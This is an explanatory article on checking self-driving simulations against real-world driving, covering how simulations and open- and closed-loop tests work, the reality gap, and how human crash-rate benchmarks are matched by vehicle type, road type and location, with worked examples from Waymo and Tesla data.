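# Checking self-driving simulations against real-world driving with matched vehicles, roads and locations

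## What a driving simulation measures and what it is compared with

A driving simulation runs a self-driving vehicle's software in a computer model of roads and traffic to see how the vehicle would behave. Developers use simulations to find faults, to compare successive software versions and, before a vehicle carries passengers without a human driver, to estimate how often it will crash. Regulators must then decide how far to trust that estimate. The estimate is trustworthy only if it agrees with what happens on real roads, and a fair check needs road records for the same kinds of vehicle, road and place.

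Developers use simulation because serious crashes are rare. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), a paper on Waymo's driverless taxis, gives US rates of 1.37 deaths and 80 injuries per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021. At that death rate, a test fleet that drove a million miles without killing anyone would provide very little evidence of safety, since human drivers cover that distance without a death almost 99 times out of 100. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, put the distance needed for a confident comparison with human fatality rates at hundreds of millions of kilometres. A software update can require new evidence, and every test mile exposes other people to the failures that developers are looking for. In simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without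 hurting anyone.

### The system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the EU, counts steering, speed control, responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling as driving, but not choosing the destination. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 on the six-level scale of the standards body SAE International, which means no human has to be ready to take over.

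A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. In 2023 Waymo's ODD covered fixed areas of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at all hours. It included roads with speed limits up to 50 mph but no freeways, and light rain but no heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand. A crash rate measured inside an ODD is weak evidence about driving outside it. The European Commission accordingly defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD.

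### One simulated drive, step by step

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts: the road and its environmental conditions, the other road users, the sensors, localization (the estimate of where the vehicle is), the vehicle's motion, and the onboard computer with its driving software. Each part can be real or simulated. A real car on a test track can brake for virtual traffic, and a real onboard computer can process synthetic camera images.

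Take a fully simulated left turn across oncoming traffic:

1. The simulator loads a map and places every road user on it, each with a position, a speed and a short history.
2. It computes what the cameras, radar and laser scanners would register. Simpler simulators skip this step and hand the driving software a list of nearby objects.
3. The driving software estimates its own position, identifies the oncoming car, plans a path and issues commands for steering, throttle and brakes.
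4. A model of the vehicle's physics turns those commands into movement.
5. A traffic model moves everyone else.
6. The clock advances by a fraction of a second, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the cycle as two functions in *ReactSim-Bench*. The first, *p*, is the driving system under test, which takes the map and everything that has happened so far and returns the next state of the ADS vehicle. The second, *q*, is the traffic model, which takes the same inputs and returns the next state of the other road users. ReactSim-Bench is a benchmark that scores traffic models on a fixed set of simulated scenarios. Each scenario starts from one second of recorded driving and runs for eight more at ten steps per second, so the cycle repeats 80 times.

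The simulation produces a log of positions and speeds. Analysts use the log to compute whether vehicles touched, how hard they braked, whether the ADS finished its route, and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two road users would collide if neither changed speed. The log does not include injuries. According to Waymo's paper, developers have to estimate them with a separate model of crash severity.

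The log also doesn't contain a crash rate. To calculate one, the developer needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened, usually measured in vehicle miles. Suppose an ADS crashes in 1 of every 100 simulated runs of that left turn and would meet the situation 100 times in a million miles of real driving. The simulation then predicts one such crash per million miles. If the situation is really ten times as common, the prediction is too low by a factor of ten, even if the simulated physics is accurate. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, likewise say that any quantitative safety estimate needs the real-world frequency of every scenario in which the system fails.

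### Where the traffic and the sensor data come from

The easiest way to get realistic traffic in a simulation is log replay, in which the other road users repeat the movements that a sensor-equipped car once recorded around it. Their behavior is realistic as long as the ADS drives exactly as the recording car did. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when it drives differently. They took 2,636 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving, and gave the ADS vehicle a feasible path that differed from the recorded one in turning direction, lane or speed. At least one replayed vehicle collided with the ADS vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios. The researchers had selected the scenarios and paths to create conflicts, so this is not a general failure rate for log replay, but it shows why replayed cars are unsuitable for tests that depend on other vehicles giving way.

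In a crash reconstruction, investigators use reports and physical evidence to work out how the vehicles probably moved, and the simulator plays the crash out. If the developer then changes one thing, such as the driver, and runs the simulation again, the result is a counterfactual simulation. Reconstructions are based on less detailed data than sensor logs provide. Eisemann and colleagues, who use German accident reconstructions among other data, note that this source lacks accurate trajectories and covers only selected accidents.

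Generated traffic comes from a behaviour model, which may be a set of rules with adjustable settings or a neural network trained on recordings. Its vehicles can respond to the ADS, but because the model generates those responses, someone has to check them. Eisemann and colleagues prefer this approach to pure replay because a model that reproduces the statistics of recorded traffic can supply any number of variations on it.

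The choice of sensor data is separate from the choice of traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulation benchmark, combines replayed traffic with rendered sensor data. The simulator renders what the ADS's sensors would capture from wherever it has driven, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. Rendered images are synthetic even if the renderer was trained on real footage.

Tests also differ in whether they are open-loop or closed-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the system's actions do not affect future states. The software receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the test measures how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle goes where the software steers it, and the next input depends on where it ended up. Small errors can then build up until the vehicle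 is somewhere the software's training data never covered.

Open-loop results predict closed-loop results poorly, at least when the open-loop measure is distance from the human path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven driving systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The rank correlation between path error and closed-loop score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better scores. With so few systems, that correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which also rewards progress and penalizes predicted collisions, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. However, it ranked one very cautious system third, and that system came fifth in closed loop, where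 driving too slowly loses points. All the closed-loop scores came from CARLA, a driving simulator, so they don't show which system would drive best on a real road.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list what each kind of test cannot establish by itself. Combined with the classification in *DriveE2E*, the list comes to this:

| Kind of test | Other road users | Sensor data | Cannot establish by itself |
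|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop test | Recorded | Recorded | Recovery from the system's own errors; interaction with others |
| Closed-loop simulation with replayed traffic | Recorded; do not react | Rendered | How others would respond to the ADS |
| Closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic | Behaviour model | Usually rendered | Whether the result holds on real roads |
| Driving on real roads | Real | Real | Controlled comparisons that outsiders can repeat |

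### Three comparisons that pass for one

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers use words such as realism, fidelity and validity loosely. A claim that a simulator "matches reality" can be based on any of three quite different comparisons.

One type of comparison is between simulated and real traffic. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compared how surrounding vehicles reacted to the ADS vehicle in several simulators with how the same vehicles had moved in the recordings, using 288 closed-loop scenarios. In World Engine, the strongest of the earlier simulators, vehicles reacted about twice as hard as the real ones, with a median peak acceleration (including braking) of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3 m/s². The timing of their first reactions matched the recordings much better. Agreement on such measures would show that the surrounding traffic behaved realistically, but not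 that the ADS behaves the same way in simulation as on the road. The ADS might misread the rendered images, or the real vehicle might brake later than the simulated one.

To find out whether a simulator's results hold on the road, testers have to run the same ADS through the same situation in simulation and in a real vehicle. The difference between the two runs is the reality gap. A small gap would establish that the simulator's results carry over to the road for situations like those tested, but not that the ADS is safe. If the ADS hits a pedestrian dummy at the same speed in both runs, the simulator is accurate but the ADS has a serious fault.

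To judge whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safer than people, analysts compare its crash rate with a human crash-rate benchmark, the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash. The usual measure is the crashed-vehicle rate, the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by total miles driven, written as incidents per million miles. Road type, population density and vehicle use all affect crash rates, so analysts match the data by restricting or reweighting it until both sides cover the same vehicle types, road types and locations. A prospective assessment, done before deployment, has to take the system's rate from simulation, while a retrospective assessment, done afterwards, can take it from road records.

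An ADS can beat the human crash-rate benchmark on the road even when the simulator's forecast was wrong. Suppose the simulator forecasts 0.1 crashed vehicles per million miles, the human benchmark is 3, and the ADS's road record is 1. The ADS's crash rate is a third of the human benchmark but ten times the forecast. The credibility of a simulated rate below the benchmark depends on the other comparisons, which check whether the simulated traffic is believable and whether the system behaves in simulation as it does in a car. Sources also disagree about how much a favourable rate proves. The European definition of unreasonable risk requires only a comparison with manual driving. Waymo's paper argues that a lower crash rate than the general driving population is not enough on its own, because that population includes people who drive drunk, distracted or drowsy.

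### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its output agrees with real data. Validation means checking the simulator's output against real data that was not used for calibration.

Suppose a simulator produces 60 crashes over a distance in which one city's records show 30. The developer shortens the simulated drivers' reaction time until the count drops to 30. This match is very weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the developer would have kept adjusting it until the counts agreed. Longer gaps between cars might have produced the same 30. If reaction time was the wrong thing to change, the error remains and may reappear when the developer simulates a second city with faster roads. Comparing the simulator's results with the second city's records is the real test, provided the developer has not already used those records to adjust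 the simulator.

In *Calibration and validation of microscopic traffic flow models*, Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner (2004) measured the effect in a much simpler setting, with cars following one another on a closed track and no junctions, pedestrians or rain. On a test track in Japan, nine cars with precise satellite positioning followed a lead car eight times, while the lead driver imitated the stop-and-go of traffic near intersections. The researchers fed the movements of the car in front into ten models of how drivers follow one another, and tuned each model until its predicted gaps were as close as possible to the measured ones. The errors were 12% to 17% on the tuning data and generally 17% to 22% on other data. In some cases, though, the errors on other data reached 60%, because the models had been fitted too closely to one particular situation. The tuning errors alone were not enough to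 detect this.

The same caution applies to simulators built from real recordings. When Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted 235 studies of the reality gap, they separated real data used as input to a method from real data used to test it. Even if a simulator uses real streets and trajectories, there may be no evidence that an ADS behaves the same way in it as on real roads.

### False confidence and false alarms

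A poor simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. If it makes driving easier than it is in reality, it misses failures that would occur on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence, and it can put a dangerous vehicle on the street. If the simulator reports failures that do not recur in reality, it raises false alarms, and engineers waste time looking for faults in the ADS that are really faults in the simulator.

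A single flaw in a simulation can both hide real crashes and create false alarms. If simulated cars brake twice as hard as real ones, an ADS that cuts in too closely would pass the test with a manoeuvre that would end in a crash on the road. If the same ADS were driving behind one of those cars, the abrupt braking could cause a rear-end collision that would not happen in real traffic. Replayed cars tend to cause false alarms, because they drive into an ADS that slows down earlier than the recorded driver did.

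The errors can also cancel out in the totals. Suppose an ADS would crash in 10 of 1,000 situations on the road and also crashes in 10 in the simulator, but only 4 of those situations are the same. The crash rates match exactly, even though the simulator misses 6 real crashes and produces 6 that would never happen on the road. Only a comparison of each situation would reveal these errors.

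## Human crash rates for the same vehicles, roads and places

In a fair human crash-rate benchmark, the crashed vehicles and the miles both come from the kind of driving that the ADS does. No agency publishes such a rate. Police record the crashes, highway departments estimate the miles, and their records classify vehicles and roads differently.

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) combines the records for the United States and for three counties with driverless taxis: San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa (which includes Phoenix, Arizona). All the authors worked for Waymo, whose taxis look safer when the human crash rate is high. But the data are public and the paper includes the filtering rules, so anyone can repeat or dispute the calculation.

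### From police files to a crashed-vehicle rate

The researchers divided the roughly 5.93 million crashes that US police recorded in 2022 by the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove that year, which gives 1.86 crashes per million miles. Several earlier studies mistakenly compared a rate like this directly with the crash rates of self-driving cars, even though the two are in different units. Police record a collision between two human drivers as one crash, while operators of self-driving cars count each of their vehicles that crashes.

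Scanlon and colleagues illustrate this with a town of six cars that each drive 2,000 miles a year. Two of the cars collide, and another runs off the road. That makes two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one per 6,000 miles, but three crashed vehicles, or one per 4,000 miles. Nationally, the 5.93 million crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, an average of 1.78 per crash, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 3.29 per million miles. If an analyst compared an ADS's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate, an ADS that crashed exactly as often as people do would look 78% worse.

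The researchers next filtered by vehicle type. Driverless taxis are passenger cars, so they removed heavy trucks, buses and motorcycles from both the crashes and the mileage. Where police had not recorded a vehicle's type, they assumed that the share of passenger vehicles was the same as among vehicles of known type. The filter raised the national rate by only 4%. It made the most difference in Los Angeles (7%) and almost none in Maricopa County.

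Road type mattered more. The taxis then drove only on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways and similar highways. Excluding highways raised the passenger-vehicle crash rate by 19% nationally, 10% in Maricopa County, 21% in Los Angeles and 33% in San Francisco. The filter was imperfect because each database describes roads differently. For Arizona, the researchers relied on street names and speed limits. For California, they excluded every road under state highway jurisdiction, including some slow ones. The national sample of non-fatal crashes identifies only interstates, so the national "street" rate still includes some other freeways and is probably a little low.

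Splitting the data by county had a larger effect again. The police-reported street rate was 3.39 crashed vehicles per million miles in Los Angeles and 5.86 in San Francisco, against 4.10 for the country. The full set of 2022 rates, all in incidents per million miles, is as follows:

| Vehicles, roads and severity | United States | Maricopa (Phoenix) | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
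| All vehicles, all roads, police-reported | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads, police-reported | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets, police-reported | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| Same vehicles and streets, any reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 | 1.54 |
| Any injury, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 | 2.26 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
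| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Death | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

Severity describes the whole crash. If four cars collide and one airbag opens, all four count as vehicles in an airbag crash. The San Francisco death rate is based on only 34 vehicles, so a few more or fewer crashes would change it noticeably.

### Severity and unreported crashes

Companies that operate self-driving cars have had to report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. When Scanlon and colleagues wrote, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, required these companies to report every impact that caused any property damage, injury or death. For human drivers, the threshold for a police report was $1,000 of damage in California, $300 in Arizona, and a vehicle needing a tow in Pennsylvania. Many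 drivers whose crashes meet the threshold never call the police.

Early comparisons often ignored this. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reviews several, including one by Favarò and colleagues (2017) that set 23.8 self-driving crashes of any kind per million miles against 2.0 reported human crashes. Blanco and colleagues (2016) made a fairer comparison for Google's test cars, which had 11 crashes in 1.27 million miles of autonomous driving. Only four were serious enough for a police report, a rate of 3.2 per million miles. That was higher than the 1.92 crashes per million miles that police recorded nationally, but lower than 4.2, the researchers' estimate of all human crashes that should have led to a report. With only four crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Google's rate ran from 0.4 to 11.4, so the data could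 not show whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

Analysts can handle underreporting by comparing only outcomes that both datasets record in much the same way, such as airbag deployments and deaths, or by estimating the number of unreported crashes. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, they multiply the reported number by 1/(1 − *u*). NHTSA's researchers estimated that about 32% of non-fatal injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to police, which gives multipliers of 1.47 and 2.48.

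The injury correction is modest, and Scanlon and colleagues recommend showing results both with and without it. The correction for minor crashes is little better than a guess. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, but Blanco and colleagues, who used recordings from instrumented cars, put the share at 84%, which means multiplying the reported count by 6.25. The national street rate for crashes of any severity is 8.9 per million miles with NHTSA's estimate and 19.8 with Blanco's. An ADS with 12 such crashes per million miles would be 34% worse than human drivers under NHTSA's estimate and 39% better under Blanco's.

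San Francisco's police-reported data also seem to be missing many minor crashes. California requires police to send injury crashes to the state database but not property-damage crashes, and some forces send few or none of those. In the 2022 data, 68% of police-reported crashed vehicles on San Francisco's streets were in injury crashes, compared with 29% nationally. Crashes in a dense city full of pedestrians may injure people more often, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. If San Francisco had the national proportion, its police-reported rate would be above 13 rather than 5.86. The city's health department compared hospital and police records and found that even among severely injured vehicle occupants, 39% had no police report.

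For these reasons the researchers prefer airbag, serious-injury and fatal crashes to police-reported ones. They advise against using the tow-away rate, since a self-driving car may need a tow for a damaged sensor when a human driver would drive home. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a more recent comparison, handles uncertain reporting by setting lower and upper bounds on police reportability for both the ADS and the human crashes. A developer comparing a simulator's output with any of these rates also has to choose an outcome the simulator can produce. Impact speed can indicate whether an airbag would have opened, but it says little about whether anyone would have called the police.

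### Weighting rates by road type

An overall crash rate is a mileage-weighted sum of the rates on each type of road:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r*₁ is the crash rate on the first type of road, *w*₁ is the share of miles driven there, and the shares sum to 1. In 2022, San Francisco's passenger vehicles drove about 45% of their miles on surface streets, where they had 5.86 police-reported incidents per million miles. Subtracting the street totals from the all-road totals gives a highway rate of about 3.22. The overall rate is then 0.45 × 5.86 + 0.55 × 3.22, or about 4.4, which matches the published 4.39 apart from rounding.

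Suppose a driverless fleet that uses only San Francisco's streets has 5.0 police-reported incidents per million miles. That is 14% higher than the human rate for all roads (4.39) but 15% lower than the human rate for streets alone (5.86). The street comparison is fairer because human drivers' highway miles lower the all-road rate, and the fleet drives no highway miles. The missing property-damage reports affect both human rates, so neither percentage would be safe to publish as a finding about a real fleet.

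The same arithmetic applies to simulated driving. Suppose an ADS has 1 crash per million simulated miles on freeways and 4 on streets. If 80% of the simulated miles are on freeways, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 crashes per million miles. If only 20% are, the rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4. The second rate is more than twice the first, even though the software and its crash rate on each type of road are the same.

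Such a total could mislead people even if the simulation had no errors. If human drivers have 4.1 crashes of the same severity per million miles on streets, a score of 1.6 from the freeway-heavy simulation would make the ADS look 61% safer. On streets, where the taxis will work, it would be only 2% safer. If the developer publishes the crash rate and mileage for each road type, anyone can reweight the rates to match a particular fleet, which they can't do with a single total.

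### Freeway rates

Self-driving cars' crash rates on freeways should be compared with human rates on freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), again from Waymo, calculated these human rates in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* as companies prepared to carry passengers on freeways. They used 2023 data from five urban areas and matched crash locations and road names with a federal road map. If a road was a freeway for only part of its length, they counted a crash as a freeway crash only if it happened within 400 metres of a mapped freeway section.

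Street rates were higher than freeway rates in every area and at every severity, and 1.7 to 2.8 times as high for crashes with a reported injury. Comparison with a human rate for all roads would therefore make an ADS that drives on freeways look better than it should, and one that stays on streets look worse.

Crash rates differed just as much between cities. Human-driven vehicles on Atlanta's freeways had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, nearly 3.5 times the rate of 0.7 in Phoenix. Differences in reporting could explain part of this, but airbag crashes, which the researchers consider comparable across states, varied by a factor of 2.9. Fatal-crash rates ranged from 5 per billion miles in Phoenix to 14 in Atlanta, so a fleet that matched Atlanta's human drivers would have nearly three times the fatal-crash rate of Phoenix's. The study did not test why the cities differ, but possible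 reasons include traffic density, road design, speeds and seat-belt use. A simulator built with Phoenix's traffic could easily give the wrong crash rates for Atlanta.

### Where and when a fleet drives

A county is still a large place. A taxi fleet follows its customers, so it may spend most of its time downtown while the county average includes quiet residential streets. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, also from Waymo, corrected for this by dividing each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. They calculated the human street rate in each cell and weighted it by Waymo's mileage there:

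reweighted human rate = Σ(*mₛ* × *λₛ*) ÷ Σ*mₛ*

Here *λₛ* is the human crashed-vehicle rate in cell *s*, and *mₛ* is the number of miles Waymo drove there. The formula is the same as the one for road types, except that it sums over places. It estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles across the county as Waymo does.

The correction, based on 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, raised San Francisco's police-reported crash rate by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08. It raised the rate by 14% in Maricopa County and 21% in Los Angeles. The correction also raised the serious-injury crash rate by 47% in San Francisco but did not clearly change it in Los Angeles. Fatal crashes were too rare for a confident estimate in either city.

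For a street-only San Francisco fleet at 5.0 incidents per million miles, these choices matter more than most plausible differences in driving skill:

| Human rate used for San Francisco, 2022 | Rate per million miles | How the fleet at 5.0 appears |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, all vehicles, all roads | 2.59 | 93% worse |
| Crashed vehicles, all types, all roads | 4.24 | 18% worse |
| Crashed passenger vehicles, all roads | 4.39 | 14% worse |
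| Crashed passenger vehicles, surface streets | 5.86 | 15% better |
| Same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 38% better |

The last row applies only to a fleet that drives where Waymo does. A human rate that is fair to a fleet one year may be wrong the next, even if human drivers haven't changed, because the fleet may be driving in different places. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and reweighting lowered the human rate for that period. It began to raise the rate as the service spread to the busier northeast. In Arizona, Waymo's early fleet was confined to the suburb of Chandler, and the reweighted human rate was almost identical to the county average.

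Time of day had a smaller effect. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and those hours have more crashes per mile. Weighting by time alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. The hourly data on human mileage came from 2016 and covered all road and vehicle types. Chen and colleagues did not have the data to adjust for place and time together. Multiplying the two corrections would be wrong because the busiest places may also be the busiest at night.

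Most of these adjustments favour Waymo, and Waymo employees calculated them, but outside evidence supports the idea behind them. Goodall, at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, studied how often other drivers rear-ended self-driving test cars in California between 2014 and 2020. It happened 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human-driven cars in a national study of instrumented vehicles. When Goodall restricted the human data to business and industrial areas, which are more like the places where companies tested, the human rate rose to 7.6. Matching for location this way reduced the gap from almost five times the human rate to a little over twice.

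### Tesla's comparisons

Matching can also remove an apparent advantage. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to supervise it, so it is Level 2 driver assistance, not an ADS. From 2018, Tesla published the average distance between crashes for its cars with Autopilot on and for those driven by hand with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On average, the figures implied 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot.

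Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, checked how much of that difference came from the roads. A study that recorded 25 Teslas had found that 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manually driven miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. Tesla did not publish separate crash rates for freeways and other roads, so Goodall used a ratio from the national study of instrumented cars, in which vehicles crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

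In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If the crash rate on other roads was 2.01 times the freeway rate, and 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, Autopilot would have had about 22.3 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere (0.93 × 22.3 + 0.07 × 44.9 = 23.9). Goodall then weighted those two rates by the road shares in the national study, 28% freeway and 72% other roads, and got 38.6. The same steps gave 49.5 for driving without Autopilot. The adjustment reduced the gap in that quarter, from a crash rate 51% lower with Autopilot to one 22% lower. Over all 11 quarters, the average gap fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them the crash rate was higher with Autopilot.

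The result depends heavily on the borrowed ratio between crash rates on freeways and elsewhere. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, whereas Goodall's ratio came from a broader group of severe and police-reportable crashes. For airbag crashes alone, the national study recorded about the same rate on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26). With that ratio, almost all of Tesla's advantage would have remained. But the airbag rates came from only about nine crashes. The 2025 freeway study, with far more data, found that airbag crash rates were higher on streets than on freeways in all five urban areas. This supports a correction in Goodall's direction but does not establish its exact size.

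Tesla has since changed its method. Its November 2025 safety report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that a human driver still has to watch, separates highway from non-highway driving. Tesla says federal data contain no comparable split, so it divides a single national collision rate into highway and non-highway rates, using the proportions it sees in manually driven Teslas. The resulting US averages were one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere.

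This is better than the earlier reports, which Electrek (2025) criticized for comparing mostly highway driving with a national average for all roads. Still, the highway figure for the average American is an estimate based on Tesla drivers. Under that estimate, non-highway driving is three times as dangerous per mile as highway driving, while the 2025 freeway study found ratios of 1.7 to 2.8 for injury crashes. The difference does not prove Tesla wrong, because that study used a different crash severity and covered only five urban areas. A national average also can't reflect the large differences between cities.

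The crashes being compared also differ in severity. For the US average, Tesla uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, but it counts crashes of its own cars mainly when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. In the 2022 national street data, 1.78 vehicles per million miles were in tow-away crashes and 0.97 were in airbag crashes. This could make Tesla's system look nearly twice as safe as it is relative to the average driver. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* raises the same objection, adds that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear, and concludes that the report proves nothing useful about safety. A Reuters investigation in May 2026 found that Tesla's methods had inflated its safety statistics about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*.

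Comparing the system with Teslas driven by hand avoids the mismatch in severity. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its case for approval in Europe, now separates highways, arterials, urban collectors and local access roads. It reports major-collision rates for the system that are 40% to 69% lower than for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it does not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation.

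Tesla's safety ratio for Europe partly reflects the types of road driven. EVWire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with the system on and 627 in 1,295.7 million km without it, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times safer. But the system drove 64% of its distance on highways, while manual drivers covered only 45% of theirs there. At the manual collision rate for each road type, the distance the system drove would have produced about 40 collisions. It had 12, so the ratio matched by road type is about 3.4. That is still a substantial advantage, at least if drivers did not switch the system off whenever driving became difficult. Koopman argues that they probably do, which leaves the system with the easier miles.

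### The miles needed for a reliable result

A well-matched human rate is of little use if the ADS has driven too few miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet must drive before a real difference is likely to show. They set a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. A standard formula reproduces their figures:

*M* = (1.96√*h* + 0.84√*a*)² ÷ (*h* − *a*)²

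*M* is the distance in millions of miles, *h* is the human crashed-vehicle rate per million miles, and *a* is the true rate of the ADS. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With the national street rates for 2022, the distances, in millions of miles, are:

| Outcome | ADS at 25% of human rate | ADS at 50% | ADS at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 2.5 | 6.4 | 28.2 |
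| Injury crash, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.7 | 14.8 | 65.6 |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 92.8 | 240 | 1,065 |
| Death | 560 | 1,451 | 6,429 |

Over each distance in the middle column, human drivers would have about 26 crashes of that severity, and an ADS with half the human rate would have about 13. Human drivers take 6.4 million miles to have 26 police-reported crashes and 1.45 billion miles to have 26 fatal ones. For an ADS with three-quarters of the human rate, the test needs about 116 human crashes instead of 26, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

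The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Goodall cites its estimate that 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than the national average. *Driving to Safety* uses a human rate of 10.9 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of going 275 million miles without a death, and 100 cars averaging 25 mph would cover that distance in 12.5 years.

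Scanlon and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths when they should have counted vehicles in fatal crashes, of which there were 43% more than deaths in 2021. Even so, Scanlon and colleagues calculate required driving distances of the same order of magnitude. The two papers differ more in how much safer than people they assume an ADS to be. Kalra and Paddock used an ADS only 20% safer as their reference, for which the formula requires about 10 billion miles for fatal crashes. An ADS that is 75% safer needs about a twentieth of that distance.

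Detecting a difference from human drivers takes more miles on freeways because humans crash less often there. To detect a 25% improvement, a fleet would need 21 to 75 million freeway miles for police-reported crashes and 8.4 to 21.4 billion for fatal ones, depending on the city. All these distances assume that the human crash rate is correct. Driving more miles reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not correct a human rate taken from the wrong roads.

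Serious crashes may not follow the same pattern as minor ones, so an ADS's record on minor crashes, which soon accumulate, may not predict its record on serious ones. In the freeway study, rear-end collisions made up 45% to 53% of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrian crashes made up 1% or less of police-reported crashes but 9% to 21% of fatal ones. An ADS could therefore avoid nearly all rear-end collisions and achieve an excellent overall rate, yet still be bad at detecting pedestrians on an unlit freeway.

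### Differences that remain after matching

Scanlon and colleagues could match only vehicle type, road type and county, mainly because the public mileage data include little else. Some of the remaining differences favour human drivers and others favour self-driving cars.

Differences in weather probably bias the comparison in the ADS's favour, because the human rate includes crashes in the heavy rain and thick fog that Waymo's cars avoid. Correcting for this would require removing both the crashes and the miles driven in bad weather from the human data, but no public source records those miles. Chen and colleagues think such weather is too rare where Waymo operates to matter much, but they cannot check this.

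Vehicle age can greatly affect crash comparisons. Tesla's US average describes cars that are more than 12 years old on average, many without automatic emergency braking. In the November 2025 report, Tesla's system went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, against 1.5 million for the US average, a ratio of 5.9. Koopman points out that Teslas driven by hand with active safety features went 5 million, which cuts the ratio to 1.8. That ratio would still reflect any differences in who used the system and when. The older US fleet is a reasonable comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace today's traffic, but it does not isolate the effect of the driving software.

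Human crash rates also vary with driver age. In the national study of instrumented cars, drivers aged 16 to 24 had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 501 for those aged 40 to 54. Tesla owners are disproportionately between 50 and 70, and when Goodall adjusted for this, Tesla's crash rates rose by about 11%. An ADS has no age, so the analyst has to choose which human drivers to compare it with. In other work, Goodall estimated that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at about two-thirds of the general rate, so an ADS would have to crash about a third less often than the general public just to match them.

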